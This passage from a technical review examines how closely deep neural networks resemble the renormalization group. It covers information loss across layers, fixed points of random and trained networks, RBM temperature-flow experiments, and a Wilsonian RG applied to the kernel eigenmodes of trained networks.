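The loss varies widely between steps. ResNet-50 alternates between layers that reduce the number of channels and layers that expand it, and the expanding layers lose almost nothing at any depth. Four of its layers with identical shapes scored 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38. Much of the variation follows from how many directions a layer's input actually occupies relative to the layer's number of output channels. These scores are lower bounds on what can be recovered, since more powerful decoders recovered more. The difference between trained and random weights also varied across architectures, so learning alone does not explain the loss.

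### The dispute over compression during training

Other researchers have studied whether networks lose information as they train. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained small networks with up to seven hidden layers on 12 binary inputs, which gives 4,096 possible patterns. They reported a short fitting phase, in which the layers gained information about the labels, followed by a much longer compression phase, in which the layers lost information about the input. They believed that this loss was largely responsible for the absence of overfitting.

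The reported loss of information depends on how it is measured. With 4,096 equally likely input patterns, H(X) is 12 bits, and a layer keeps all 12 bits if it gives each pattern different activations, however close those activations are. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby sorted each neuron's activation into 30 bins before measuring the information, so they treated patterns as identical when their activations fell into the same bins.

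Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, traced the compression to the activation function. The original networks used tanh, which flattens out at −1 and +1. In a single neuron that computes tanh(wx), increasing a small weight w spreads the outputs over more bins, so the measured information rises. Once w is large, nearly all outputs land in the two end bins, and the measured information falls to about one bit. A ReLU neuron's output has no upper limit, so its measured information keeps rising as w grows. Networks trained with ReLU showed no compression phase in their ReLU layers, yet they could still generalize. With continuous inputs and no noise, the true mutual information is generally infinite, so the binning determines the measured value.

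The idea held up better for inputs irrelevant to the task. When Saxe and colleagues gave networks some of these inputs, the hidden layers lost information about them, even though information about the input as a whole could rise. This loss happened while the network was fitting the labels, with no separate phase afterwards.

Later work has tried to avoid the problem of infinite information. *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) used noisy layers and found no clear large-scale compression phase. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (Nothnagel and Geiger, 2026) used neurons that output only 0 or 1, which makes the information finite. Even then, 10,000 test images give a reliable estimate only in layers of up to about ten neurons. In wider layers, the estimate saturates at the logarithm of the number of images, whatever the network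 is doing.

Staying within that limit, Nothnagel and Geiger trained 375 networks. In most experiments, the layers ended training with at least a quarter less information about the input than at their peak. One network trained on handwritten digits ended with slightly more than log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits, which suggests it kept little besides the identity of the digit. But more compressed representations did not consistently generalize better, and the relationship varied with the task, the architecture and the regularization.

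Compression during training does occur in some networks, which is relevant to the version of the analogy that treats training as the flow. The claim that each layer is an RG step concerns the information lost between one layer and the next in a single trained network, and that loss could be present before training.

### A curve that both systems share

Erdmenger, Grosvenor and Jefferson (2022), in *Towards quantifying information flows*, made the comparison across depth directly. They used the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence,

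D(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p/q),

with p the starting distribution and q the distribution after some number of RG steps or layers. In the Ising model they removed spins by summing over them. Their networks had tanh activations, random initial weights and up to 30 layers, almost all of the same width. In both systems the relative entropy rose steeply and then levelled off. For networks trained on handwritten digits, each layer closed between 32% and 45% of the remaining gap to the plateau.

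After a correction for the reduced number of spins, this quantity compares the original distribution with one in which the surviving spins keep their joint distribution and coin tosses replace the rest. For the chain at K = 1, it is 0.34 bits per original spin after one step, 0.45 after two and 0.47 after three, where it levels off. The plateau equals one bit minus the chain's entropy per spin. This is the total correlation per spin in the original chain, so the quantity stops growing once the surviving spins are nearly independent.

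This also explains why the measure cannot locate a phase transition. The entropy per spin of the two-dimensional Ising model does not jump at the critical temperature, so the plateau doesn't either. Erdmenger and colleagues could check this only at and below the critical coupling, because above it their approximation gave impossible negative values. Random networks also have two phases. Different inputs grow more alike with depth if the initial weights vary little, and similar inputs drift apart if the weights vary a lot. The measure's curves looked alike on both sides of the transition. Erdmenger and colleagues explain that the transition shows up in the correlation between two inputs, while in a wide network their measure depends only on the width of each layer's bell curve.

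The experiment also gives evidence against reading the curve as a sign of feature learning, because the curve had the same shape before and after training, though training raised the plateau somewhat. The curve mostly reflects the network's structure, which resembles an RG calculation in how one layer's distribution follows from another's. Erdmenger and colleagues distinguish this structure from learning, which changes the weights.

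### Layers with different jobs

The RG's exponents, the y in δ′ = b^y δ, come from repeating the same coarse-graining step. Separate weights in each layer do not rule out such repetition, because Koch-Janusz and Ringel's algorithm also learned a new rule at each step. It used the same criterion each time, however, so it should learn the same rule again when the system is self-similar. One can therefore ask whether successive layers of a trained network do the same thing to their inputs.

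Successive layers apparently do not repeat one coarse-graining step in Boltzmann machines trained on magnets. In *A Deep Dive into the Connections Between the Renormalization Group*, a bachelor's thesis at Caltech, Taylor (2023) stacked three such machines on Ising data and estimated the correlation-length exponent ν from each layer's output. The exact value is 1. Block spins gave 0.98, 0.97 and 0.97 after successive steps, while the machines gave 1.17, 0.73 and 0. These numbers are rough, since the fits to the machines' data were poor and ordinary simulations used for comparison gave values from 1.18 to 1.93. Still, the block-spin estimates stayed nearly constant on the same small lattices, whereas the machines' output had almost no correlation left by the third layer.

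The intrinsic dimension of a layer's representations is the number of coordinates needed to locate one representation among the others. Ansuini, Laio and colleagues found in 2019 that this dimension first rises with depth and then falls in trained image classifiers, but stays nearly flat in untrained ones. If each layer repeated the same coarse-graining step, the dimension would fall from the start.

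*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how each layer of a transformer language model adds two corrections to a running vector at every position, one from attention and one from a small feed-forward network. The vector has the same number of components at every layer, and every position is kept.

In 2024, Lad, Gurnee, Tegmark and colleagues tested how much the order of the layers matters by deleting single layers or swapping neighbouring ones. The models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy without retraining. Changes to the middle layers did the least damage, and changes near the beginning and the end did the most. They proposed four stages: the early layers combine pieces of words with their surroundings, the next build up features, later ones start to assemble a prediction, and the last ones sharpen it. Neighbouring layers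 within a stage may be close to interchangeable, which is at least compatible with a repeated step, but the work changes from one stage to the next.

In 2025, Skean and colleagues compared layers by using their representations for 32 other language tasks, such as classifying and grouping texts. The best layer was often near the middle, and using it instead of the last layer raised average scores by 2% to 16%. This rise and fall in usefulness across layers does not fit a repeated coarse-graining step that keeps selecting the same kind of information.

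Csordás, Manning and Potts, also in 2025, found that layers in the second half of several language models contribute much less to the running vector than those in the first half, and that skipping them has less effect. They then fitted linear maps from the layers of a shallow model to those of a deeper one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the middle of one model corresponded to the middle of the other. If every layer were an RG step of fixed size, layer 10 of the shallow model should match layer 10 of the deeper one. The result is still consistent with a flow in which a deeper model takes smaller steps, but the step size would then be a property of the model and not of the data.

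### A constant rate of improvement

The best evidence for regularity across layers comes from two laws found by He and Su. In 2023 they measured how widely the representations of each class scatter in a classifier, relative to the distance between classes. After training, every layer reduced this ratio by roughly the same factor. *A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (He and Su, 2024) reports a similar law for language models, in which each layer improves next-token prediction by about the same factor. This law held for transformers and for RWKV and Mamba models, which process text differently.

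An equal factor of improvement at each layer can be consistent with the finding that later layers contribute less, because the absolute gains shrink. If each layer cuts the prediction error by 10%, the first takes it from 1 to 0.9, and the twentieth takes it from 0.135 to 0.122. The two studies also measure different things, and a small change to a vector can make a prediction much easier to read from it.

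An equal factor at each layer looks like the RG's b^y, but it does not require the layers to repeat one operation. Suppose the points within each class scatter along four directions, with variances 4, 2, 1 and 1, and the distance between the classes stays fixed. Layer one removes the scatter along the first direction, layer two along the second and layer three along the third. The total scatter halves each time, from 8 to 4 to 2 to 1, even though each layer performs a different operation and applying any of them twice in a row would have no further effect.

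Self-similarity means that the whole distribution looks the same after rescaling, so a single number that shrinks by a constant factor at each step cannot establish it. The RG also does not shrink every quantity by a constant factor. The coupling K in the chain, for example, loses a larger share of its value at each successive step. The factor is constant only close to a fixed point and in suitable variables.

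The steady rate has a simpler explanation in at least one case. *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (2023) proves, under assumptions that include balanced weights in neighbouring layers, that the scatter measure falls at least geometrically across the layers of a deep linear network. Such a network has no activation functions, so multiplying its weight matrices together gives a single matrix that computes the same output. It has no hierarchy of features, and the steady rate reflects how training divides one linear operation among many layers.

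### Repeating a layer literally

Some networks do apply the same map repeatedly. The Universal Transformer of 2018 used the same weights at every depth. In 2025 Geiping and colleagues trained a language model with 3.5 billion parameters that loops a core of four layers, with two layers before it and two after. The number of passes varied at random during training and averaged 32. Running more passes at test time improved the model's answers to reasoning problems, up to a point.

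If s is the state of the core and e is the processed input, each pass computes

s′ = R(e, s)

with the same R. This satisfies the demand for repetition better than any ordinary network. But s has as many components after the hundredth pass as before the first, and the core receives e afresh each time. A detail that one pass ignores is available again in the next. In the RG, a step sees only what the previous step left over, and this is why details that have faded cannot return. The loop is closer to an iterative calculation that improves an answer until it settles, a behaviour that belongs with the fixed points of repeated layers.

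### Depth and the critical magnet

If depth helps networks because each layer handles one scale, it should help most with a magnet near its critical point, where there is structure at every scale. Morningstar and Melko (2017), in *Deep Learning the Ising Model Near Criticality*, trained a shallow restricted Boltzmann machine and three kinds of deep network to generate spin configurations, and compared how well they reproduced energy-related quantities near the critical point. Accuracy depended essentially on the number of neurons in the first hidden layer, and neither depth nor the type of network made much difference.

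This is not so surprising in hindsight, since a single layer with one hidden unit per bond is enough to represent the distribution. The result covers one family of generative models and does not show that depth is useless elsewhere. On the random hierarchy model, where every level needs its own rule, deep classifiers needed far less data than two-layer ones. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but depth helped greatly there and made little difference on the self-similar data, which is the opposite of what one would expect if deep networks owed their success to repeating an RG step.

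### Neighbourhoods that depend on the input

An RG calculation stays manageable because coarse-graining roughly preserves locality. Greenspan and colleagues note that a step may generate longer-range interactions, but that a well-defined scheme suppresses them at large scales. Convolutional networks have a similar locality built in, since each filter covers a small patch and a unit can respond to distant parts of the image only through many intermediate layers.

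Attention instead computes, at each position i, a weighted average Σ_j a_ij v_j over the current and all earlier positions j. The weight a_ij is proportional to exp(q_i·k_j), where the vectors q, k and v are computed from the current representations of the tokens. The representation of a pronoun can therefore include information taken directly from a name 500 words back. In their proof, Nikolaou and colleagues separate two prompts that differ at an early token by setting one attention head so that the last position gives almost all its weight to that token, however far away it is.

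Physicists apply the RG to magnets whose interactions decay slowly with distance, so long-range interactions alone would not rule out renormalization. A bigger difficulty is that the weights a_ij depend on the text. In the Ising model, the coupling between two sites is the same in every configuration, so the same grouping of sites works for all of them. In a transformer, two positions can interact strongly in one sentence and hardly at all in the next. They can also interact in one layer and not in another, because each layer computes its own weights.

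If attention weights defined which tokens are neighbors, the grouping would differ from prompt to prompt, because the weights depend on the variables they connect. There would then be no common set of couplings to follow from layer to layer. Physicists do something similar for disordered magnets, where the couplings vary randomly from place to place, by removing the strongest bond first. But those couplings stay fixed in a given sample while the spins fluctuate.

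Even without attention, it can be hard to say which units are neighbours. In Taylor's stack of Boltzmann machines, the first layer's weights connected each hidden unit to nearby spins, but those of the second and third layers often joined units at opposite ends of the array, because training does not favour any particular order of hidden units. Tracing the connections back to the original spins restored some of the locality. By a strict test, based on the most distant spins in each unit's block, about half the units in the second layer and a quarter in the third responded to a compact region.

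## Fixed points across depth

Most of the RG's explanatory power comes from fixed points, which define the relevant perturbations and explain why different systems share critical exponents. A similar claim about a network must specify which map is repeated, what it acts on and what it leaves unchanged. Theorists can specify all three exactly for networks with random weights, but they have only candidates for trained networks.

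### Two inputs in a random network

Take a wide ReLU network without biases, and draw each weight at random with mean zero and variance C/n, where n is the number of neurons in the layer below. Feed the network two inputs of equal length. Each neuron computes one weighted sum per input, z₁ and z₂, and over the random weights these two sums are jointly Gaussian. Call their common variance q and their correlation c. The next layer applies the ReLU function σ and forms new sums with fresh random weights, so

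q′ = C·E[σ(z₁)²] and q′c′ = C·E[σ(z₁)σ(z₂)],

where E is the average over the Gaussian distribution.

The ReLU replaces negative values with zero, which halves the mean square. Hence q′ = Cq/2, and the standard choice C = 2 keeps the strength of the signal constant, a little like the rescaling in an RG step. Only cases in which both sums are positive contribute to the second average. Roberts and Yaida work out the integral by writing c = cos ψ, where ψ is the angle between the two representations. Dividing by q′ then gives

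c′ = [sin ψ + (π − ψ) cos ψ]/π.

For orthogonal inputs, ψ is a right angle and c′ is 1/π. Applying the map repeatedly raises c from 0 to 0.32, 0.49, 0.60 and then 0.68. It reaches 0.87 after ten steps and 0.996 after a hundred, when the angle has shrunk from 90 degrees to about 5.

The only fixed point is c = 1. Near it, one layer changes the angle ψ to approximately ψ′ = ψ − ψ²/(3π). The angle is unchanged to first order, so the departure from the fixed point is marginal. The second-order term makes the angle shrink slowly, roughly as 3π/ℓ after ℓ layers. Among activation functions made of two straight pieces meeting at zero, such as the ReLU, only the purely linear one preserves every angle.

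### Ordered and chaotic networks

Most random networks approach their fixed points much faster. Each layer multiplies the mean squared difference between two nearly identical representations by

χ = C·E[σ′(z)²],

where σ′ is the slope of the activation function. With tanh activations and random biases, q settles at a constant value after a few layers, and χ is then also the slope of the correlation map at c = 1.

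If χ is below 1, the network is in the ordered phase and all inputs converge. With χ = 0.9, a small gap 1 − c falls to 35% of its size after ten layers and to 0.003% after a hundred. If χ is above 1, the network is in the chaotic phase. Identical inputs stay identical, so c = 1 is still a fixed point, but the slightest difference grows until c settles at another fixed point below 1, where unrelated inputs also end up. In either phase, the similarity between the outputs of a deep enough network doesn't depend on how similar the inputs were. Gradients also vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic one.

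At the boundary χ = 1, the approach to the fixed point is no longer exponential. In *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks*, Tamai, Okubo and colleagues (2025) calculated that the boundary for tanh networks is at a weight parameter √C of about 1.396 when the biases have standard deviation 0.3. The calculation assumes infinite width, but networks with only 50 neurons per layer come close to this value. In much narrower networks the ordered state is stable throughout, so the transition needs many neurons, as a phase transition in a magnet needs many spins. Tamai and colleagues also measured critical exponents at the boundary.

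The phases resemble those of a magnet, but the parameter that separates them has a different role. In the two-dimensional Ising model, the same RG map acts on all couplings. Tuning the magnet to its critical temperature sets the starting value of K, which then changes from step to step. In a random network, the variance of the weights is the same in every layer and determines which map acts on c, so tuning the network to the boundary between phases means choosing a map. The parameter α had a similar role in Arz's majority rules, where it determined which map acted on the spins.

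The fixed points also differ in how much structure remains. At the magnet's critical fixed point the spins still fluctuate, but at c = 1 all inputs have the same representation and no later layer can separate them. That makes c = 1 more like the K = 0 fixed point of the Ising chain, which has no structure left. Physicists want to reach the critical fixed point because they can obtain the critical exponents there, whereas network designers tune the initial weights to the boundary to delay reaching c = 1. Tamai and colleagues found that this tuning is necessary but not sufficient for the best performance on new data in deep networks.

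### Representation group flow

Roberts and Yaida, whose book grew out of work with Boris Hanin, call the change in a network's distributions from layer to layer representation group flow, which has the same abbreviation as renormalization group flow, RG flow. They start from the joint distribution of the signals in all layers and integrate out one hidden layer after another until only the output distribution is left, just as physicists integrate out the short-wavelength modes of a field. The resulting equations also show how adding a layer changes the output distribution.

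The parallel is close, but the probabilities in the Ising model are over spin configurations, while here they are over the network's random weights, with the inputs held fixed. The flow therefore describes a typical untrained network and contains no information about which images are common or what their labels are. Integrating out a layer also doesn't necessarily reduce the number of variables, because the next layer can be just as wide.

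Within these limits, one can sort departures from the infinite-width theory by whether they grow with depth. In an infinitely wide layer, the neurons are independent and Gaussian. At finite width they interact, and the effect grows in proportion to depth divided by width. The effect is on the order of 1% for ten layers of 1,000 neurons, and the infinite-width approximation fails when a network is as deep as it is wide. Roberts and Yaida call the interaction relevant because it grows. Under the definition δ′ = b^y δ, it would be marginal, because each layer adds to it instead of multiplying it by a constant factor above 1.

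This growth matters for feature learning because, in Roberts and Yaida's theory, which uses the standard scaling, a network can learn features only if it departs from the Gaussian limit. If the interaction shrank with depth, deeper networks would be closer to the lazy regime.

### Neural collapse

Training replaces the random weights with fitted ones, so the correlation map no longer has to hold. In 2020 Papyan, Han and Donoho described a different end state, called neural collapse, in classifiers that keep training after they stop making errors on the training set. In the last hidden layer, the representations of all examples in a class converge towards the class average. The class averages move to equal distances from their common centre and form equal angles with one another. For ten classes, the cosine of that angle is −1/9.

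In a random ReLU network, every pair of inputs moves towards a correlation of 1. After neural collapse, pairs from the same class have a correlation of 1, measured from the common centre, and pairs from different classes have a correlation of −0.11. The collapsed state is therefore far more useful, but it is not the fixed point of a map that repeats across depth. Training fits the last layer's weights to the output of the earlier layers, and no further layer applies them again. The steady reduction in scatter from layer to layer that He and Su found does not require a repeated operation either, although it makes the collapse look like the end of a flow.

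One could instead treat each training update as the repeated step. Neural collapse is then a minimum of the loss, and small departures from it shrink or stay the same, so it has no relevant directions, while a renormalization group critical point needs at least one. We can also infer little from neural collapse about which features the network has found. Zhu and colleagues showed in 2021 that large enough networks reach it even when the labels are random.

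### Solving for a fixed point

Deep equilibrium models, which Bai, Kolter and Koltun introduced in 2019, have fixed points by design. Instead of stacking layers, such a model uses a single layer f and solves for activations z* that the layer leaves unchanged in the presence of the input x:

z* = f(z*, x).

A root-finding algorithm solves this equation directly, which gives the result of infinitely many identical layers without the memory needed to store them.

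A one-neuron example shows how this differs from the RG. If f(z, x) = z/2 + x, the fixed point is 2x, and each pass halves the distance to it, whatever the starting value of z. Inputs of 1 and 3 therefore lead to fixed points of 2 and 6. The starting value of z eventually has no influence, but x still does because it is added at every pass. If all inputs led to the same fixed point, as different microscopic models do in the RG, an equilibrium model would be useless because its output would not depend on its input.

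The fixed point here is also a list of activations for one input, not a probability distribution. Linearizing f around it shows how quickly the passes converge, but not which features of the data matter at large scales.

### The drift towards the critical temperature

Repeated reconstruction in a restricted Boltzmann machine is closer to the RG because it acts on a whole distribution of configurations. In *Scale-invariant Feature Extraction of Neural Network and Renormalization Group Flow*, Iso, Shiba and Yokoo (2018) trained such machines on 25,000 configurations of a ten-by-ten Ising lattice, with 1,000 at each of 25 temperatures from 0 to 6. They then passed configurations back and forth between the two layers, as de Mello Koch and colleagues did later, and used a separate network to estimate the temperature along the way. The estimate drifted to about 2.27, the critical temperature, but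 went to infinity in machines with more than 100 hidden units.

Although RG flow goes the other way, the coincidence of the temperatures seemed to suggest that the machine had singled out scale-invariant configurations.

However, even an untrained restricted Boltzmann machine has a fixed point of this kind. Sampling back and forth between its layers leads to the machine's distribution from any starting state. Training makes that distribution resemble the data, which in this case were an even mixture of 25 temperatures. The fixed point's existence does not explain why this mixture should look critical.

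*Thermodynamics and Feature Extraction by Machine Learning* (2018) repeated the experiment with a magnetic field, which removes the phase transition. The drift then ended near the temperature where the specific heat peaks. Without a field, that temperature coincides with the critical temperature, so the original result did not show which of the two the machine was approaching.

Veiga and Vicente (2020), in *Restricted Boltzmann Machine Flows and The Critical Temperature of Ising models*, raised a more basic doubt. They reproduced the drift, then trained machines on data with no information about the lattice. One dataset came from the mean-field approximation, in which each spin responds only to the average of the others and the critical temperature is 4 instead of 2.269. Another contained only perfectly ordered and perfectly random configurations. In both cases the estimate still drifted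 to about 2.269. This happened even when they replaced the trained weights at every step with new random ones drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance.

The explanation lies in the network used as the thermometer. It was trained on real Ising configurations, and near the critical temperature it could not distinguish between magnetizations across a wide range. On the small lattice, the magnetization settled at 0.65 after training on Ising data and at 0.55 after training on mean-field data, and the thermometer read both as critical. Almost any process that adds some disorder to ordered spins and some order to random ones would produce the same reading. Veiga and Vicente conclude that the information about the critical temperature was in the thermometer and that the drift may be an artefact.

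Given their controls, the drift is no longer good evidence for an RG fixed point. Machines trained on Ising data may still learn something about the lattice, however. De Mello Koch and colleagues measured spin correlations directly, rather than relying only on a temperature estimate, and found rough agreement at the largest scales.

### Theorems about equal fixed points

Gong and Xia's theorems equate the end of training with an RG fixed point, and the strength of this result depends on how they define the quantities involved. For the one-dimensional Ising chain, *Interpreting Deep Learning by Establishing a Rigorous Corresponding Relationship with Renormalization Group* assigns a coupling J to the network's M outputs u₁, u₂ and so on by requiring that

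Z = exp(Ng)·E[Σ exp(J Σ u_j u_{j+1})].

Z is the sum that normalizes the probabilities of the N input spins. The outer sum runs over all inputs and the inner sum over neighbouring outputs. E averages over the random course of training. Both J and g depend on training time, and g can be chosen freely in the proof.

The proof also assumes that the best value of every weight is zero. With the sigmoid activation it uses, the trained network then outputs ½ for every input. It has learned no features at all, and the condition reduces to

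Z = exp(Ng)·2^N·exp(JM/4).

The proof uses a g whose final value makes the first two factors equal to Z, which leaves J = 0, the chain's stable fixed point. When M = N, lowering the final value of g by ¼ would make the same training end at J = 1. The theorem establishes only that a suitable g exists, so the agreement comes from the choice of g rather than from anything the network does.

Even without this freedom, agreement at zero coupling would be weak evidence, because the chain has only trivial fixed points and coin tosses also satisfy K = 0. Agreement with the nontrivial fixed point of the two-dimensional model, including its exponents, would be much less likely to happen by chance.

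The later theorem covers continuous data x with probability density proportional to

exp(−Σ θ_r (Σ x_i²)^r),

where the outer sum runs over r and the parameters θ_r play the part of couplings. Gong and Xia write that coarse-graining is not possible for such data, and use a change of scale instead. It multiplies each θ_r by a^r, where the factor a depends on the size of the change. If successive changes are to combine as RG steps do, a has to be a power of the scale. As the scale grows without limit, a then goes to zero, goes to infinity or stays at 1. In the last case nothing changes, and every distribution in the family is a fixed point.

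Gong and Xia assume that suitable fixed points exist and that the connected correlation functions of the output, which measure how its components vary together, stay the same throughout training. Much of the proof depends on the second assumption, because a complete set of these functions determines the parameters. Gong and Xia say the conclusion does not depend on the structure of the network. If so, it cannot explain what depth or any particular architecture contributes to feature learning.

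### A fixed point that needs broader data

In *Absolute abstraction* (2024, revised 2026), Orientale Caputo, Seiffert and colleagues argue that depth alone cannot lead to a useful fixed point, and that the range of the data has to grow as well. They describe a representation as a probability distribution over n features, each on or off, ordered from the broadest to the most detailed. Each step of their RG adds a new broadest feature that is on or off with equal probability, switches all the features off with probability α, and drops the most detailed feature. They adjust α to keep the entropy of the representation constant.

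With two features and α fixed at ½, every starting distribution leads to the same one after two steps. Both features are then off with probability 0.69, only the broad one is on with probability 0.19, and the other two patterns have probability 0.06 each. Further steps leave these probabilities unchanged. For any number of features, each value of the entropy has a unique fixed point. It comes from what Orientale Caputo and colleagues call the Hierarchical Feature Model, in which a pattern's probability falls exponentially with the position of its most detailed active feature.

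Removing features from this model without adding any leads to a distribution in which the features are either all off or all random. Orientale Caputo and colleagues therefore conclude that coarse-graining is not enough to define an RG, and that new information has to enter at each step. Something similar happens in physics, where zooming out on an infinite lattice always brings new spins into view. By contrast, two steps reduce Kadanoff's 81 spins to one, and repeated coarse-graining exhausts a single image of fixed size in the same way.

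The example also shows the weakness of the argument. After as many steps as there are features, features from the added coin tosses and the resets have replaced the entire original representation. The fixed point follows from the assumption that new data contribute a broad feature unrelated to all the old ones. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained networks approach this fixed point.

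Orientale Caputo and colleagues tested this with stacks of restricted Boltzmann machines and with autoencoders, networks that compress an input into a few variables and reconstruct it. They started with handwritten digits, in some cases only the digit 2, then added letters, pictures of clothing and, for some of the stacks, photographs. In the autoencoders, the compressed representation came closer to the predicted fixed point as the networks got deeper and the data more varied. With six hidden layers and the broadest data, the ten most frequent patterns in the representation were the ten that the theory ranks highest.

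The results for the stacks were less regular. At a given depth, the representation first approached the Hierarchical Feature Model as the data broadened and then moved away from it. Orientale Caputo and colleagues acknowledge that their networks had limited capacity and their data a limited range. Their comparison also has some freedom, because they fitted the model's one parameter and searched for the order of hidden units that gave the best match, since the theory does not determine which unit corresponds to which feature.

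Even in the favourable cases, the approach to the fixed point does not happen as one input passes through one network. Each increase in the variety of the data required further training, and each layer added to the autoencoders required a new network.

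## Renormalizing the distribution of trained networks instead of the layers

The most literal application of the RG to deep learning acts on the probability distribution of trained networks rather than on their layers. Training the same network many times, with fresh random weights and noise, gives a slightly different function from inputs to outputs each time. These functions have a probability distribution, as the configurations of a magnet do, so one can remove some of the variables, rescale the rest and see how the distribution's parameters change. The variables are the amounts of each kernel eigenmode in the network's output. The eigenmodes are ranked from largest eigenvalue to smallest, and this rank serves as the scale. Modes with larger eigenvalues are easier to learn and correspond to longer wavelengths.

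### The Gaussian starting point

The calculation starts from an infinitely wide network whose training combines gradient descent with weight decay and random noise, and continues until the distribution of outputs stops changing. The kernel is the covariance of the network's outputs before training, so the labels have no influence on it. Let f_k be the amount of eigenmode k in the output, y_k the amount in the target function, λ_k the eigenvalue and P the number of training examples. After averaging over random training sets, and with fairly strong noise, the probability of a function is proportional to

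exp(−½ Σ [f_k²/λ_k + (P/κ)(f_k − y_k)²]),

where κ is the strength of the noise. The first term describes the untrained network and the second penalizes errors. No term links two different modes, so each f_k is an independent Gaussian variable, with mean

λ_k y_k / (λ_k + κ/P).

The network therefore learns a mode almost completely if λ_k is far above κ/P, and hardly at all if it is far below. In many real datasets the eigenvalues roughly follow a power law, λ_k ∝ k^(−1−α) with α positive. The network then learns half of the target's component at rank

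k_P = (P/κ)^(1/(1+α)).

With α = κ = 1 and eigenvalues k^(−2), the threshold k_P is 10 for 100 examples. The network then learns 80% of mode 5 and 20% of mode 20. With 400 examples, the threshold rises to 20.

Modes far beyond the threshold keep nearly the same distribution as in the untrained network. An RG calculation can start with these modes and stop near k_P, so the amount of data determines where it ends.

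### Removing modes without rescaling

In the Gaussian formula, removing one mode has no effect on the others. *Wilsonian Renormalization of Neural Network Gaussian Processes* (Howard, Jefferson, Maiti and Ringel, 2024) includes a coupling between modes that this formula neglects. The coupling arises because two eigenmodes that are uncorrelated over all possible inputs are usually slightly correlated over any 100 of them, so a network that fits 100 examples cannot fully separate the two.

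Howard and colleagues remove the unlearnable modes a thin slice at a time, hardest first. To the modes that remain, a removed mode looks like extra noise in the training labels. If σ² is the noise variance that the regression allows for (the ridge parameter, which has the role of κ above), the flow is simply

σ_c² = σ² + c,

where c is the sum of the eigenvalues removed so far. It stops at the first learnable mode.

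For eigenvalues k^(−2), 100 examples and σ² = 1, removing every mode above the tenth adds only about 0.095 to the ridge and shifts the threshold from 10 to 9.6. The effect is much larger when σ² = 0. The Gaussian formula would then make every mode learnable from any number of examples. But the modes above rank k contribute noise of about 1/k, so the threshold condition λ_k = σ_c²/P becomes 1/k² = 1/(kP), which gives k = P. A hundred examples are therefore enough to learn about a hundred modes, as expected from a hundred equations. Howard and colleagues present this argument as a heuristic because the approximation is only marginally valid there, but it gives the same power law for the error as an earlier, more explicit calculation.

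The simple flow assumes that the removed eigenmodes, evaluated at random inputs, look Gaussian and independent of the remaining ones. If they don't, the ridge depends on the input. In a toy example, the inputs x are Gaussian, the kernel has only the modes x and x² − 1, and the target x⁵ − 10x³ + 15x is uncorrelated with both, so the standard theory predicts an average output of zero. Removing the mode x² − 1 makes errors count less where (x² − 1)² is large, and under this weighting the target is correlated with x. Averages over many random training sets of 100 examples showed the small slope that the calculation predicts.

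This procedure coarse-grains but does not rescale. Each step leaves fewer modes, so no model can map to itself, and there are no fixed points from which to define relevance. Howard and colleagues leave relevance and universality classes to future work.

### Adding the rescaling

Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel supply the missing step in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*. If Λ is the highest rank, they remove the modes between Λ/ℓ and Λ and then multiply the rank of every remaining mode by ℓ. With Λ = 1,000 and ℓ = 2, modes 501 to 1,000 disappear and mode 500 gets the label 1,000. Stretching a power law gives the same power law up to a constant factor, which a change in the units of f absorbs. In the simplest case, only the ratio r = P/κ changes:

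r′ = ℓ^(1+α) r.

This has the form δ′ = b^y δ with y = 1 + α, so r is a relevant parameter. The fixed point is r = 0, a Gaussian distribution with a power-law spectrum and no influence from data. With α = 1 and ℓ = 2, r rises from 100 to 400 and the threshold rises from 10 to 20. The threshold should double because the old mode 10 is now labeled 20. The threshold k_P equals r^(1/y), just as the inverse correlation length of a magnet is proportional to t^(1/y).

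The simplest case also requires the target to follow a matching power law, y_k² ∝ k^(−1−β) with β = 1 + α. For other values of β, another parameter tracks the overall size of the fluctuations.

Finite width makes the distribution of outputs slightly non-Gaussian, and so do loss functions other than squared error. Peraza Coppola and colleagues represent such effects by a single coupling U, which multiplies the term

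P [Σ (f_k − y_k)²]².

U is relevant because it grows as the flow moves towards the learnable modes. Every other perturbation in this theory whose formula contains no explicit inverse powers of k is also relevant. The natural perturbations therefore all grow, whereas most perturbations in a typical physical theory shrink. This means the flow by itself does not explain why the details of a network should stop mattering.

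The simplification comes from the amount of data instead. More examples raise k_P, so the flow stops earlier and U grows less. For α = κ = 1 and β = 2, going from 100 examples to 10,000 weakens the effect of the interaction at the threshold by a factor of 10 to 100. Two networks with different values of U therefore become more alike as the data increase, and both approach the Gaussian theory. Physicists call the corresponding behaviour at high energies asymptotic freedom. However, the corrections shrink only as powers of P, and Peraza Coppola and colleagues warn that they may still be significant at any realistic amount of data.

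In simulations of noisy training on an artificial regression problem with α = 0.2, β = 0.3 and a weak interaction, the renormalized theory predicted the average error in each mode better than either the Gaussian theory or an ordinary first-order correction. The largest deviations were at intermediate ranks, near the threshold.

### Two models on one trajectory

The flow can also relate models trained on different amounts of data. Peraza Coppola and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 examples and looked for settings that would give the same errors with 500. Halving the data without changing the settings made the errors larger. They ran the flow with ℓ = 2, used it to get new values of κ and U, and undid the relabelling of the modes. With these values, the model trained on 500 examples had the same average error as the original in each mode the two models share.

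The two models lie on the same RG trajectory. Peraza Coppola and colleagues suggest that this could better justify hyperparameter transfer, in which engineers tune settings such as the learning rate on a small model and reuse them, with adjustments, on a large one.

Much of the adjustment in the demonstration is simple rescaling. P enters the theory only through P/κ and PU, so if the removed modes had no effect, halving κ and doubling U would compensate for halving P. The RG supplies the correction for the removed modes. The demonstration also depends on strong regularization, and the more practical case of increasing a network's width is left to later work.

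### Where the flow departs from a magnet's

Ranking the modes gives the theory a scale but no locality, because the term with U multiplies the squared error in every mode by the squared error in every other. Mode 3 therefore interacts with mode 300 as directly as with mode 4, whereas the spins of an Ising model interact with their neighbours.

The theory also lacks translation invariance. All sites of a regular lattice are equivalent, so waves can interact only if their wavenumbers add up to zero. A network's inputs are not equivalent in this way, so no such rule limits which eigenmodes can interact.

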